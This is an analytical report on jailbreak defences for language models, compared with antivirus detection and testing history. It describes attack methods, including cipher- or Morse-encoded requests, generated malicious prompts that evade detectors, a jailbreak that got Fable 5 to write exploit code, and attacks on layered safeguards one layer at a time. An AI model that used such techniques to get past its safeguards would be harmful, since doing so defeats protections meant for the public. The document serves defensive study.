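Training the filter on imitations of one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of modified versions that were not in the training data by a factor of more than 15. For instance, the filter was trained on requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher or as numerical character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Training on repeated copies of the original examples left an average success rate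 of 12% across both sets of attacks, compared with about 1.3% after training on 1,000 imitations of each.

In another method, a language model wrote text patterns that match the observed jailbreaks, much like antivirus signatures. After one example, this method reduced the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 15, but it lost much more of its effect when the attacks changed.

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the defender already has an example of a successful jailbreak. They assume that a slower check can identify harmful answers after the model has sent them, so they leave out the time it takes to notice an attack. The modified attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who could keep trying against the updated filter might do better. Peng and colleagues accept that people who know the method may design attacks around it, and they warn against relying on quick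 repairs where a single answer can do great harm. Quick repairs are more useful if an attacker needs many exchanges, or tries the jailbreak on minor requests first and so reveals it early.

A filter's developer can look for new attacks itself instead of waiting for attackers. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) from Palo Alto Networks describe a system for this in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*. A language model writes malicious prompts based on known ones, and a small detector from Protect AI tries to tell them from harmless prompts. The system bases the next round on the malicious prompts that the detector missed, which it can also paraphrase.

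The most aggressive version reduced the detector's accuracy from 96% to 37% after one round and to 32% after ten. Half of the prompts were harmless, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Since the system paraphrased the harmless prompts too, the drop may reflect many new false alarms as well as misses.

Retraining on the new prompts raised the detector's accuracy on a separate test set from 82% to about 94%. Nearly all of the gain came from flagging fewer harmless prompts. The original detector passed 70% of them, and the best retrained versions passed about 90%. The original already caught 93% to 98% of attacks, depending on the type, and retraining raised this by at most about six percentage points. When Chen and colleagues disguised the test prompts with paraphrases, odd punctuation and new formatting, most retrained versions caught fewer attacks than the original. For role-play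 attacks, the detection rate of the two versions that passed the most harmless prompts fell from about 98% to 88%. The original caught more partly because it flagged most prompts of any kind, including 72% of the disguised harmless ones.

HASTE therefore made the detector more usable, but the evidence that the detector would stop new attacks is weak, because the attacks in the separate test set came from the same collection as those that seeded the training. A better test would order the attacks by date, as Pendlebury and colleagues did with apps, and test the retrained detector on jailbreaks that appeared later. Chen and colleagues did find that reusing successful attacks halved the number of rounds needed for most of the improvement. Neither this study nor Peng's measured how long a company takes to repair a filter in use.

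### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The best-documented repair of 2026 followed the US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, both released on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on the evening of June 11 that it had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The next day the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

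A weakness in the safeguards seems to have been the main reason for the order, but official accounts differ. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, not on a phone call. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its security concern.

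Anthropic disputed that the finding justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask and that the government's response went far beyond the evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

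The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block the technique. The repair took Anthropic at most 18 days, a period that also included negotiations and outside testing. Nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 during that time because users had lost access to the model on the evening of June 12, about three days after its release. Switching a model off is the fastest way to stop a jailbreak, but it also blocks every harmless request. The new classifier caused a milder version of this problem by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

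Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

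### Reporting a jailbreak

A laboratory can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and outsiders find many of them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outsiders often have no safe way to report the jailbreaks they find. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. According to the article, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

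OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons through bug bounties, but researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it gives permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also decide how serious each report is, using mostly unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play it down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a record of known risks could later help a plaintiff. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any company's silence.

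Anthropic's new channel for cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers and at other laboratories. They ask developers to take four steps:

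- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected companies;
- publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with an independent appeal;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of for a month or two on a narrow topic;
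- regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other.

The last step would be for laboratories to share jailbreaks with each other, as antivirus vendors share malware samples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use it. Laboratories should probably share the text of the attacks as well as their verdicts, so that each can check whether an attack works.

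For the longer run, the article proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected laboratory and coordinate publication. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. A clearinghouse would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need strong security.

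Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for individual techniques. But Google may be right that removing the underlying weakness takes much longer, as AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests. The longer timescale is still a poor reason to ignore reports, because even a temporary fix shortens the time an attacker can use a jailbreak.

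It is harder to decide when to publish an attack. Software companies traditionally had a few months to fix a flaw before its finder published it. The developer of a hosted filter could need much less time, because users don't have to install anything. But a published description might help attackers find a variant that the fix missed, or attack a model whose developer has not responded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the developer takes to fix them. These are λ and part of T, which outsiders currently have little basis for estimating.

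## False alarms and combined detectors

A company that hurries to block a new jailbreak has little time to check what else the changed filter will block. The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Nearly everything a filter or scanner checks is harmless, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Companies often combine several detectors to catch more attacks, but this can also add false alarms.

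### Rare attacks, frequent alarms

Suppose a million requests reach a filter and ten of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9.5 of about 1,010 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. When p is this small, improving d hardly helps. A filter that caught all ten harmful requests would still be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise the share to 8.7%, and for half the alarms to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

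People tend to overlook how rare the harmful cases are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates its effect on software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. A site with a few dozen computers might produce a million log records a day, which Axelsson divided into 100,000 events of ten records each. Axelsson assumed that two of those events were intrusions. Even if the software caught both, its false positive rate would have to be one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be right. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the target.

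The two intrusions a day were a guess, but the conclusion would be much the same with ten. Axelsson also had no data on how security staff react to false alarms, and relied on studies of control rooms in places like power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson repeats an old piece of advice for burglars, which is to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

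A language model filter blocks requests automatically, so nobody has to read its alarms. In the example, 99.9% of harmless requests get through, which many companies would accept. The low share of correct alarms matters more if the company also uses them for something else, such as suspending accounts or having staff read the conversations. The staff would have to read about 1,000 conversations to find nine or ten harmful ones, and might miss some of those out of boredom.

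### What a false alarm costs an antivirus vendor

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that caused its scanner to misidentify svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the scanner removed the file. The computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections, so McAfee couldn't simply send them a corrected update, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

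Counted by distinct files, this was a single false positive. It did so much damage because the same file was on every customer's computer. Customers also knew immediately whom to blame, whereas someone infected by new malware may not notice for months and may then blame the criminals.

Vendors therefore have good reason to limit what they flag. They can exempt known Windows files and trusted publishers, leave the most sensitive heuristics off by default, or withdraw a signature that causes trouble. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) may have observed such a withdrawal in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. They submitted the same malware every day to the signature engines (the parts that scan files) of 32 products, and one engine stopped detecting 586 of the 1,599 samples. They suggest that a vendor might have deleted signatures after finding that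 they also matched harmless files.

The same thing happened in 2012, when 19 of 42 engines stopped detecting at least one sample they had previously caught. In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) suggest a second explanation, that vendors may merge signatures to speed up scanning. Neither team could look inside the products to find the cause.

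A company that filters a language model has to make a similar compromise. Let p now be the probability that a particular request is harmful, L the company's loss if it answers a harmful request, and c its loss if it refuses a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

which means when p is greater than c / (c + L). Suppose a harmful answer does $1 million of damage and a wrong refusal costs $1 in lost business. Someone who had to pay for both would block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. A company that expected to pay only $1,000 of the damage would block only when the chance exceeded about one in 1,000.

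Antivirus customers suffer from both missed malware and false alarms, and complain about both. Chatbot users suffer from wrong refusals, but the victims of a jailbreak are usually other people, who may not be customers. The antivirus record therefore predicts that commercial pressure will set a filter's threshold, and push harder towards leniency than it did in antivirus. The prediction would be wrong if companies kept their filters strict despite losing customers to more permissive competitors.

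Anthropic's record mostly fits. It never sold its prototype Constitutional Classifiers, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% within about two months of launch. But under the US export controls, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in coding to get its model back on the market. Governments can evidently raise L enough to outweigh customers' complaints, at least for a while. Customers should push less for lenient filters against prompt injection, because they are also the victims of those attacks.

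### Who gets refused by mistake

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. A request for a birthday poem looks nothing like an attack, but a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells may differ from a dangerous one only in its purpose. Legitimate developers had a similar problem with antivirus software when their packing tools made their programs look like malware. People doing legitimate work in biology and computer security will therefore probably receive most of the wrong refusals.

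False alarms could fall unevenly across users. For example, suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from biologists and security specialists, and the filter wrongly flags 8% of those requests but only 0.02% of the other 990,000.

| | Harmless requests | Wrongly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 8% | 800 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.02% | 198 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 998 |

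The overall rate is still 0.1%, but 1% of the requests account for 80% of the false alarms. These figures are invented, and I ignored the ten harmful requests to keep the table simple.

Such a pattern would also make it harder to ban attackers, because repeated flags are good evidence against a user only if the filter's errors are unrelated. A company might wait for ten flags before closing an account, to avoid mistakes. That works for ordinary customers, who would get one flag in 5,000 requests, but a specialist would reach ten flags after about 125 requests because the filter keeps making the same mistake about the same kind of work.

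The evidence from 2026 fits the prediction about whom wrong refusals affect, though it doesn't show what share of them fall on specialists. Fable 5's first filters diverted most biology and chemistry requests, and virologists and toxicologists gained little when Anthropic later relaxed the rules.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) documented a similar problem by accident. To test whether language models can recognise dangerous actions by AI agents, Yang asked Claude Haiku to assess 598 risky shell scripts in batches of about ten. A filter on the platform blocked every response for four batches, so 40 scripts got no verdict. One suspicious script may have been enough to block the other nine in its batch. Yang had to drop the 40 scripts from the analysis, which could have biased the result because they probably weren't a random sample.

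In another part of the study, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the log field that names the model. Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 5 for 79% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, passwords and similar subjects, compared with 32% in a more general collection. Yang does not infer a cause. Fable 5's filters also send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a filter is a plausible cause, but the logs don't establish that. If a filter was the cause, some users may get a worse answer without knowing that a filter was involved, so they wouldn't know to complain.

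Access schemes for vetted professionals, such as the one for Anthropic's Mythos, are a response to this unevenness. In the invented example, moving all the specialists to a separate service would remove 800 of the 998 false alarms from the public one. If the ten harmful requests stayed on the public service, the share of its alarms that were correct would rise from 0.9% to 4.6%. The company could also make the public filter stricter without interrupting the specialists' work.

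Vetting has drawbacks too. Students and independent researchers may have no organisation to apply through, so they stay with the public filter and its false alarms. A vetted account is also a better target for thieves. And vetting mostly establishes who somebody is, which is weaker evidence of what a particular request is for. Antivirus scanners similarly let through programs from trusted publishers, so a criminal who steals a publisher's signing key can get malware past them.

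### Several antivirus engines at once

A company can reduce misses by lowering a detector's threshold, or by adding a second detector and blocking whatever either one flags. The second detector helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses, and antivirus researchers have measured how often that happens.

Gashi and colleagues used malware captured by decoy computers between February and August 2008. They submitted each sample to VirusTotal daily for up to 30 days. No single antivirus engine caught every sample every day, and the best one missed about one in 3,700 daily checks of a sample. But 91 of the 496 possible pairs of engines caught every sample every day, and 163 pairs did better than the best single engine.

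Combining strong engines worked best. About half of the pairs among the 14 best performers caught every sample. Combining two of the six weakest engines almost never helped much, apparently because they tended to miss the same samples. One pair of free engines caught every sample, so a buyer wouldn't necessarily have needed an expensive second product.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, analysed the same data in more detail. They excluded the six weakest engines because nobody would sensibly buy them and including them would exaggerate the benefit of adding a second engine. For most selections of the remaining engines, using two together reduced the average miss rate about tenfold.

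They also examined what happens if an administrator worried about false alarms blocks a file only when most of the engines flag it. The table shows the share of combinations that caught every sample on every day.

| Engines combined | One alarm is enough | Majority must agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 97.5% | 5.2% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 5.4% |

When one alarm was enough to count as a detection, each extra engine helped a lot. Under majority voting, extra engines also raised the number of votes needed, and the share of perfect combinations hardly changed. A compromise is to require a fixed number of votes, such as two, however many engines there are. Bishop and colleagues found that, as a rule of thumb, requiring one more vote meant adding two engines to keep the same chance of a perfect combination.

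Bishop and colleagues also tried to predict the benefit of large combinations from small ones. As engines were added, the share of combinations that missed at least one file fell too quickly to fit p<sup>N</sup>, the formula for N engines if each additional engine multiplies the share by the same factor p. The formula p<sup>N²</sup> fitted well, but they could not derive it from theory. It does not give the chance that a combination misses a particular file.

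Cukier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 922 samples from August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. This time, fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of triples caught everything, compared with about 25% and 52% in the 2008 data. Some malware got past as many as 31 engines. But majority voting worked better than before, and more than a third of the combinations in which 14 of 27 engines had to agree were perfect.

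These results probably don't carry over exactly to complete antivirus products, because the researchers tested only the signature engines. The samples were also less varied than their number suggests. In 2008, 1,054 of the 1,599 had appeared only once, but they belonged to 81 families, so an engine could detect many of them by recognising one family. VirusTotal shared poorly detected samples with the vendors during the experiment, which probably improved the results and made the engines more alike. Every file was malware, so neither dataset shows how many false alarms a second engine adds.

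### When two detectors miss the same attacks

Let two detectors each miss a share q of attacks. If their misses are independent, they both miss q² of them. If one detector's misses make the other's more likely, we have to add the covariance, which for two yes-or-no outcomes with the same rate q is ρq(1 − q). Here ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. The joint miss rate is therefore

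q² + ρq(1 − q)

For q = 10%, this gives 1% when ρ = 0 and 5.5% when ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, the second detector removes a little less than half of the misses, instead of nine tenths. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general form for detectors with different miss rates p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Correlation matters even more when the detectors are good. Two independent engines that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement over either alone. A correlation of 0.09 would reduce the improvement to about tenfold, roughly what Bishop and colleagues found. A buyer would have trouble noticing such a small correlation in a test with a few hundred attacks.

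Yang measured the joint miss rate for filters that decide whether an agent may take a proposed action, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The test used 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One filter was a set of 174 text-matching rules, much like antivirus signatures. The other four were general-purpose language models that judged each action.

Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did (29 of 560), a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of these models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

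Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two language models, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Adding the second model was worth about a third of an independent layer. Choosing one from another company made little difference, since GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together were worth about 1.26 layers under a stricter definition of a miss.

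Some of the correlation arises because certain actions are hard for every model to judge. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on the method. The rest might come from similar training data or from differences in difficulty that the method didn't detect.

A filter's miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to other filters. Yang added rules written for cloud systems, which cut the rule set's misses by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three language models had let through. A buyer who already has a language model filter should therefore ask what a second product catches that the first one misses, because a headline detection rate doesn't measure this.

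The case for combining rules with a language model is weaker than it looks from the pooled figures. The rules came from Yang's own earlier project, whose developers had added rules after seeing failures in the largest of the three collections. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in the cloud collection, which the standard rules did not cover, and 77% in the shell scripts, which came from another team. On the shell scripts, the rules' misses were only about halfway to being independent of the models' misses. Yang accepts that the study did not establish independence.

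Still, the pattern is plausible and matches how antivirus products developed. Signatures, heuristics and behaviour monitoring use different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together than two signature engines are. Anthropic's probe and text classifier likewise made different mistakes. Many commercial filters are language models trained to recognise similar attacks, so buying two of them may be more like running two signature engines.

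### False alarms add up

If a company blocks everything that either of two filters flags, its false positive rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of harmless requests that both flag. Two independent filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests wrongly flag 1.99% together, and seven would wrongly flag 6.8%. If the two filters' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, their total is about 1.5%. Filters that make the same mistakes therefore add fewer false alarms, but they also add less protection.

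In practice, combined safeguards can refuse many more harmless prompts than their separate error rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model, with four of them set to flag only 1% of ordinary instructions. In their test of wrong refusals, the complete system refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimate of 60% based on the separate safeguards. Their test sets included harmless counterparts to harmful requests, so ordinary users would have had far fewer prompts refused. But biologists and security specialists ask questions like these all the time, and the result suggests that each additional safeguard could make a product much less useful to them.

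Three Claude models wrongly flagged 16, 4 and 18 of Yang's 379 harmless actions. A system that blocked every action that any of the three flagged would have wrongly blocked between 18 and 38 of them (5% to 10%), depending on how much the models' false alarms overlapped. By this rough calculation, an agent that needs 50 actions for a task would rarely finish without an interruption.

The rates were also unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 6 of the 379 actions in one run and 76 in another. The first run's log took the model version from the operator's record, and the runs also differed in their instructions and in how Yang delivered the tasks. A company could therefore change its filter's false positive rate substantially by changing the instructions, even if it kept the same model.

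The alternative is to block only when both filters agree. In the example with ten harmful requests in a million, suppose a second filter checks the 1,010 requests the first one flagged, catching 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so nearly half are right instead of fewer than 1%. But the harmless requests that reach the second filter already looked suspicious. If it wrongly flags 30% of them, about 300 false alarms remain, and only 3% of the alarms are right. This rule also combines both filters' misses, because an attack succeeds if it gets past either one.

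Some systems avoid the choice by passing doubtful cases to a person. One of Yang's language models flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. If review counts as stopping the action, this model missed 1.4% and was the most accurate of the four. Otherwise it missed 9.8%, about the same as the other three. The right figure depends on whether reviewers read the requests carefully, and Axelsson's control-room operators are a reason not to assume they do.

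### Attackers who choose what the detectors see

The antivirus experiments and Yang's test both used attacks that nobody had adapted to the combination of detectors being tested. Most of the malware on the decoy computers was spreading automatically. All the engines would miss malware that a criminal had already perfected with Scan4you, no matter how much their mistakes differed on other files.

Language model safeguards have the same problem. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who attacks the layers one at a time can defeat a combination that stops standard attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the combined protection of their seven safeguards from separate measurements, and the estimate was too optimistic wherever they had enough data to compare it with attacks on the complete system.

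An extra layer may still make the system harder to break. An attacker who can defeat each filter with a different request still needs a single request that passes them all, and a change that gets it past one filter may make another more likely to flag it. How much harder the attacker's search becomes depends on the particular filters and on how much the attacker can learn about each, so it can't be calculated from the individual miss rates or the correlation between misses on ordinary attacks.

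## How antivirus tests went wrong and were reformed

Detectors have to be tested when nobody can calculate how well they will work. Few companies have a collection of viruses or the skill to handle one safely, so antivirus buyers have mostly relied on tests by magazines and specialist laboratories. Good results sell products, which gives vendors a reason to prepare for the tests as well as for real attacks. Vendors and testers have argued about the consequences for about thirty years.

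### Viruses in collections and viruses in the wild

Early testers ran each scanner on a large collection of infected files and ranked the scanners by how many they detected. Most of the viruses in these collections, which testers called zoos, had never infected an ordinary user's computer. Gordon pointed out in *What is Wild?* (1997) that a higher zoo score didn't show which product was better against the viruses that were spreading. Scanners also lost points for correctly ignoring files that weren't working viruses. Harley, in *AV Testing SANS virus creation* (2006), recalls testers using collections full of random text files, fragments of source code and corrupted viruses that could not run.

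Around 1993 the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses found on real users' machines. Volunteers, most of them from the antivirus industry, reported the viruses that customers had sent them. A virus entered the main part of the list if at least two volunteers reported it, and a supplementary part if only one did. The list let testers concentrate on a few hundred viruses that were causing trouble.

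By 1997 several organisations were certifying products that detected everything on the main list. They used versions of the list that were two or three months old, partly to give vendors time to catch up. Gordon found that one of these organisations, the NCSA, had certified some products that should not have passed. She visited its laboratory and learned that the staff had made fresh copies of only six polymorphic viruses. Another certifier, Secure Computing, used a thousand copies of each polymorphic virus it had managed to reproduce. A scanner that recognised only some copies of a virus could easily have passed the NCSA's test and failed Secure Computing's.

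The best-known certificate is the VB100 award, which the British magazine Virus Bulletin introduced in 1998. Under the older rules in the magazine's *VB100 Procedures*, a product passed only if it detected every sample on the WildList and raised no false alarms on a collection of clean files. Vendors submitted their own products and could not withdraw them once Virus Bulletin had accepted them for testing.

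### Why the scores stopped separating products

Bontchev's 1999 critique, *The WildList—Still Useful?*, explains why nearly every product scored close to 100%. The list contained two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses, and vendors could read it before the test. Adding detection for a few hundred known viruses is fairly easy, so the score mostly measured whether a vendor had kept up with the list. One major vendor even announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as less important.

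Bontchev thought testers should use the WildList only to reject products. A product that failed would be too bad to consider, and the rest would only qualify for further tests. This works if a failure reveals a serious weakness, but failures under the VB100 rules often didn't. In October 2010, 14 of 38 products failed, according to ESET (2010), whose own product passed. *The "undead" WildList*, by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, attributes most such failures to requirements other than detection, such as the ban on false alarms.

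Suppose a product raises half a false alarm per test on average, and its false alarms are independent. The chance of at least one in a given test is

1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 39%

The product would fail about two in five tests even if its quality never changed, so a buyer could learn very little from one round.

The list also gave a distorted picture of which viruses were spreading. According to Bontchev, users mostly reported viruses that their scanner could not remove. Researchers had stopped receiving reports of one old virus, Cascade, and some thought it had died out. Alan Solomon, who ran an antivirus company, then deliberately released a version of its scanner that could not remove Cascade, and many reports came in. Another virus uploaded a file to the website of Bontchev's employer whenever it spread, so Bontchev knew it had infected tens of thousands of computers. The WildList required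 samples, and only two users sent them in.

By 2007 the list had fallen far behind. Marx and Dessmann (2007) report in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* that their laboratory, AV-TEST, was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month, while the WildList had added an average of 13 a month since 1995. These figures exaggerate the gap, because each copy of a polymorphic virus can count as a new file. But the list also excluded malware that doesn't copy itself, such as Trojan horses, which one vendor found made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007. Only 11 of the 84 listed reporters had anything to report in May 2007.

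Mary Landesman defended the list in Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007). She argued that a clear standard had improved detection across the industry, and that vendors had to share samples with each other to meet it. That is plausible and compatible with the criticism, because a test can force poor products to improve without showing which of the good ones is best.

### Consumer Reports makes its own viruses

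In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tried to test whether scanners could recognise viruses their vendors had never seen, which the WildList could not measure. With the help of a security consultancy, it created 5,500 variants of known viruses and tried them on 12 products. Evon Beckford of the magazine's publisher explained in Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses* that customers need scanners that predict new threats because vendors cannot update their signatures instantly.

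Vendors were furious that Consumer Reports had created new virus variants to test antivirus products. In *Virus-creating magazine slammed* (Dunn, 2006), Graham Cluley of Sophos compares the test to lighting fires around the country to see which fire station puts them out fastest. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin saw no need for new viruses when criminals were already writing plenty. Igor Muttik of McAfee objected that the magazine couldn't know whether its variants were the kind users were most likely to encounter (Sunbelt Blog, *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*).

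Harley's more serious technical objection was that altering a virus can easily break it, and Consumer Reports had published too little about its method for outsiders to tell whether its variants still worked. If many didn't, the test could have ranked the scanners in reverse order, because the one that flagged the most files would have raised the most false alarms.

The magazine also had defenders. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked in *SANS NewsBites* (2006) why anyone buys antivirus products if they don't do well against new viruses, and said vendors should thank Consumer Reports. Seltzer (2006), in *Ethics and Virus Testing*, noted that security researchers who write code to exploit software flaws are widely respected, although their work has done more damage. Seltzer also thought the risk of an escape was small because no well-known case existed.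 Bontchev had described a lesser-known one, in which somebody at an American company downloaded a virus to test antivirus products and accidentally infected 3,500 workstations. Because that virus already existed, the case supports careful handling more than it supports a ban on writing new viruses.

Many vendors preferred the retrospective test, in which the tester stops updating a scanner and then tries it on newer malware. Seltzer, who had run one, saw that a longer wait provides more new samples but leaves the tested scanner further behind the one on sale by the time the results come out.

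Harley was right that the samples have to work, but a tester can check that a variant still runs and spreads. The objection therefore applies more to how Consumer Reports did the test than to creating variants. Both kinds of test also leave out malware authors who try their malware against the scanner before releasing it.

### Testing the whole product

Vendors and testers met in Reykjavik in 2007 to discuss testing, and almost everyone there agreed that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects its users. The following year they founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again* describes it as a non-profit organisation open to vendors, testers, academics, reviewers and publications. AMTSO published principles for testing and, later, a formal standard.

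One important change was to test the whole product instead of just its file scanner. When a user clicks on a malicious link, a modern product can block the web address, recognise the downloaded file, or stop the program after it starts to misbehave. A test that scans files in a folder measures only the second defence, and may underestimate a product that relies on the other two. In a whole-product test, the tester switches on every layer of protection, exposes the computer to current threats, and records whether each attack succeeds. But each attack takes much longer to run than a file scan, so the tester can use fewer of them.

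Testers also began to report false alarms more fully. In a test that scored only detection, a scanner that flagged every file would come first. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015) is an appendix devoted to harmless files that products had flagged.

The VB100 still tests only file scanning, but Virus Bulletin has changed the samples and the pass mark. The table compares the older procedures with two later versions of the *VB100 Methodology*, both since replaced by newer ones.

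| Rules | Malware samples | Detection needed to pass | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Older procedures | WildList | 100% | none |
| Version 1.2 | WildList | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Version 1.4 | 1,000 to 2,000 recent samples | 75% | 0.05% |

With about 100,000 clean files, the last column works out to ten false alarms under version 1.2 and 50 under version 1.4. Vendors can't prepare for version 1.4's samples by reading a public list, although the version looks much more lenient. It also has grades, from D at 75% detection to A+ at 99.5%, so a pass provides more information than it used to. The 75% threshold still applied in the last test of 2025, according to the vendor Emsisoft, whose product got an A.

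Virus Bulletin warned in version 1.2 that the VB100 test was not suitable for comparing products or judging their full protection. The advice was sensible, but vendors have little reason to repeat it in their marketing. ESET passed every VB100 test it entered from 2002 to 2020, then left the programme to concentrate on tests it considered a better match for current threats.

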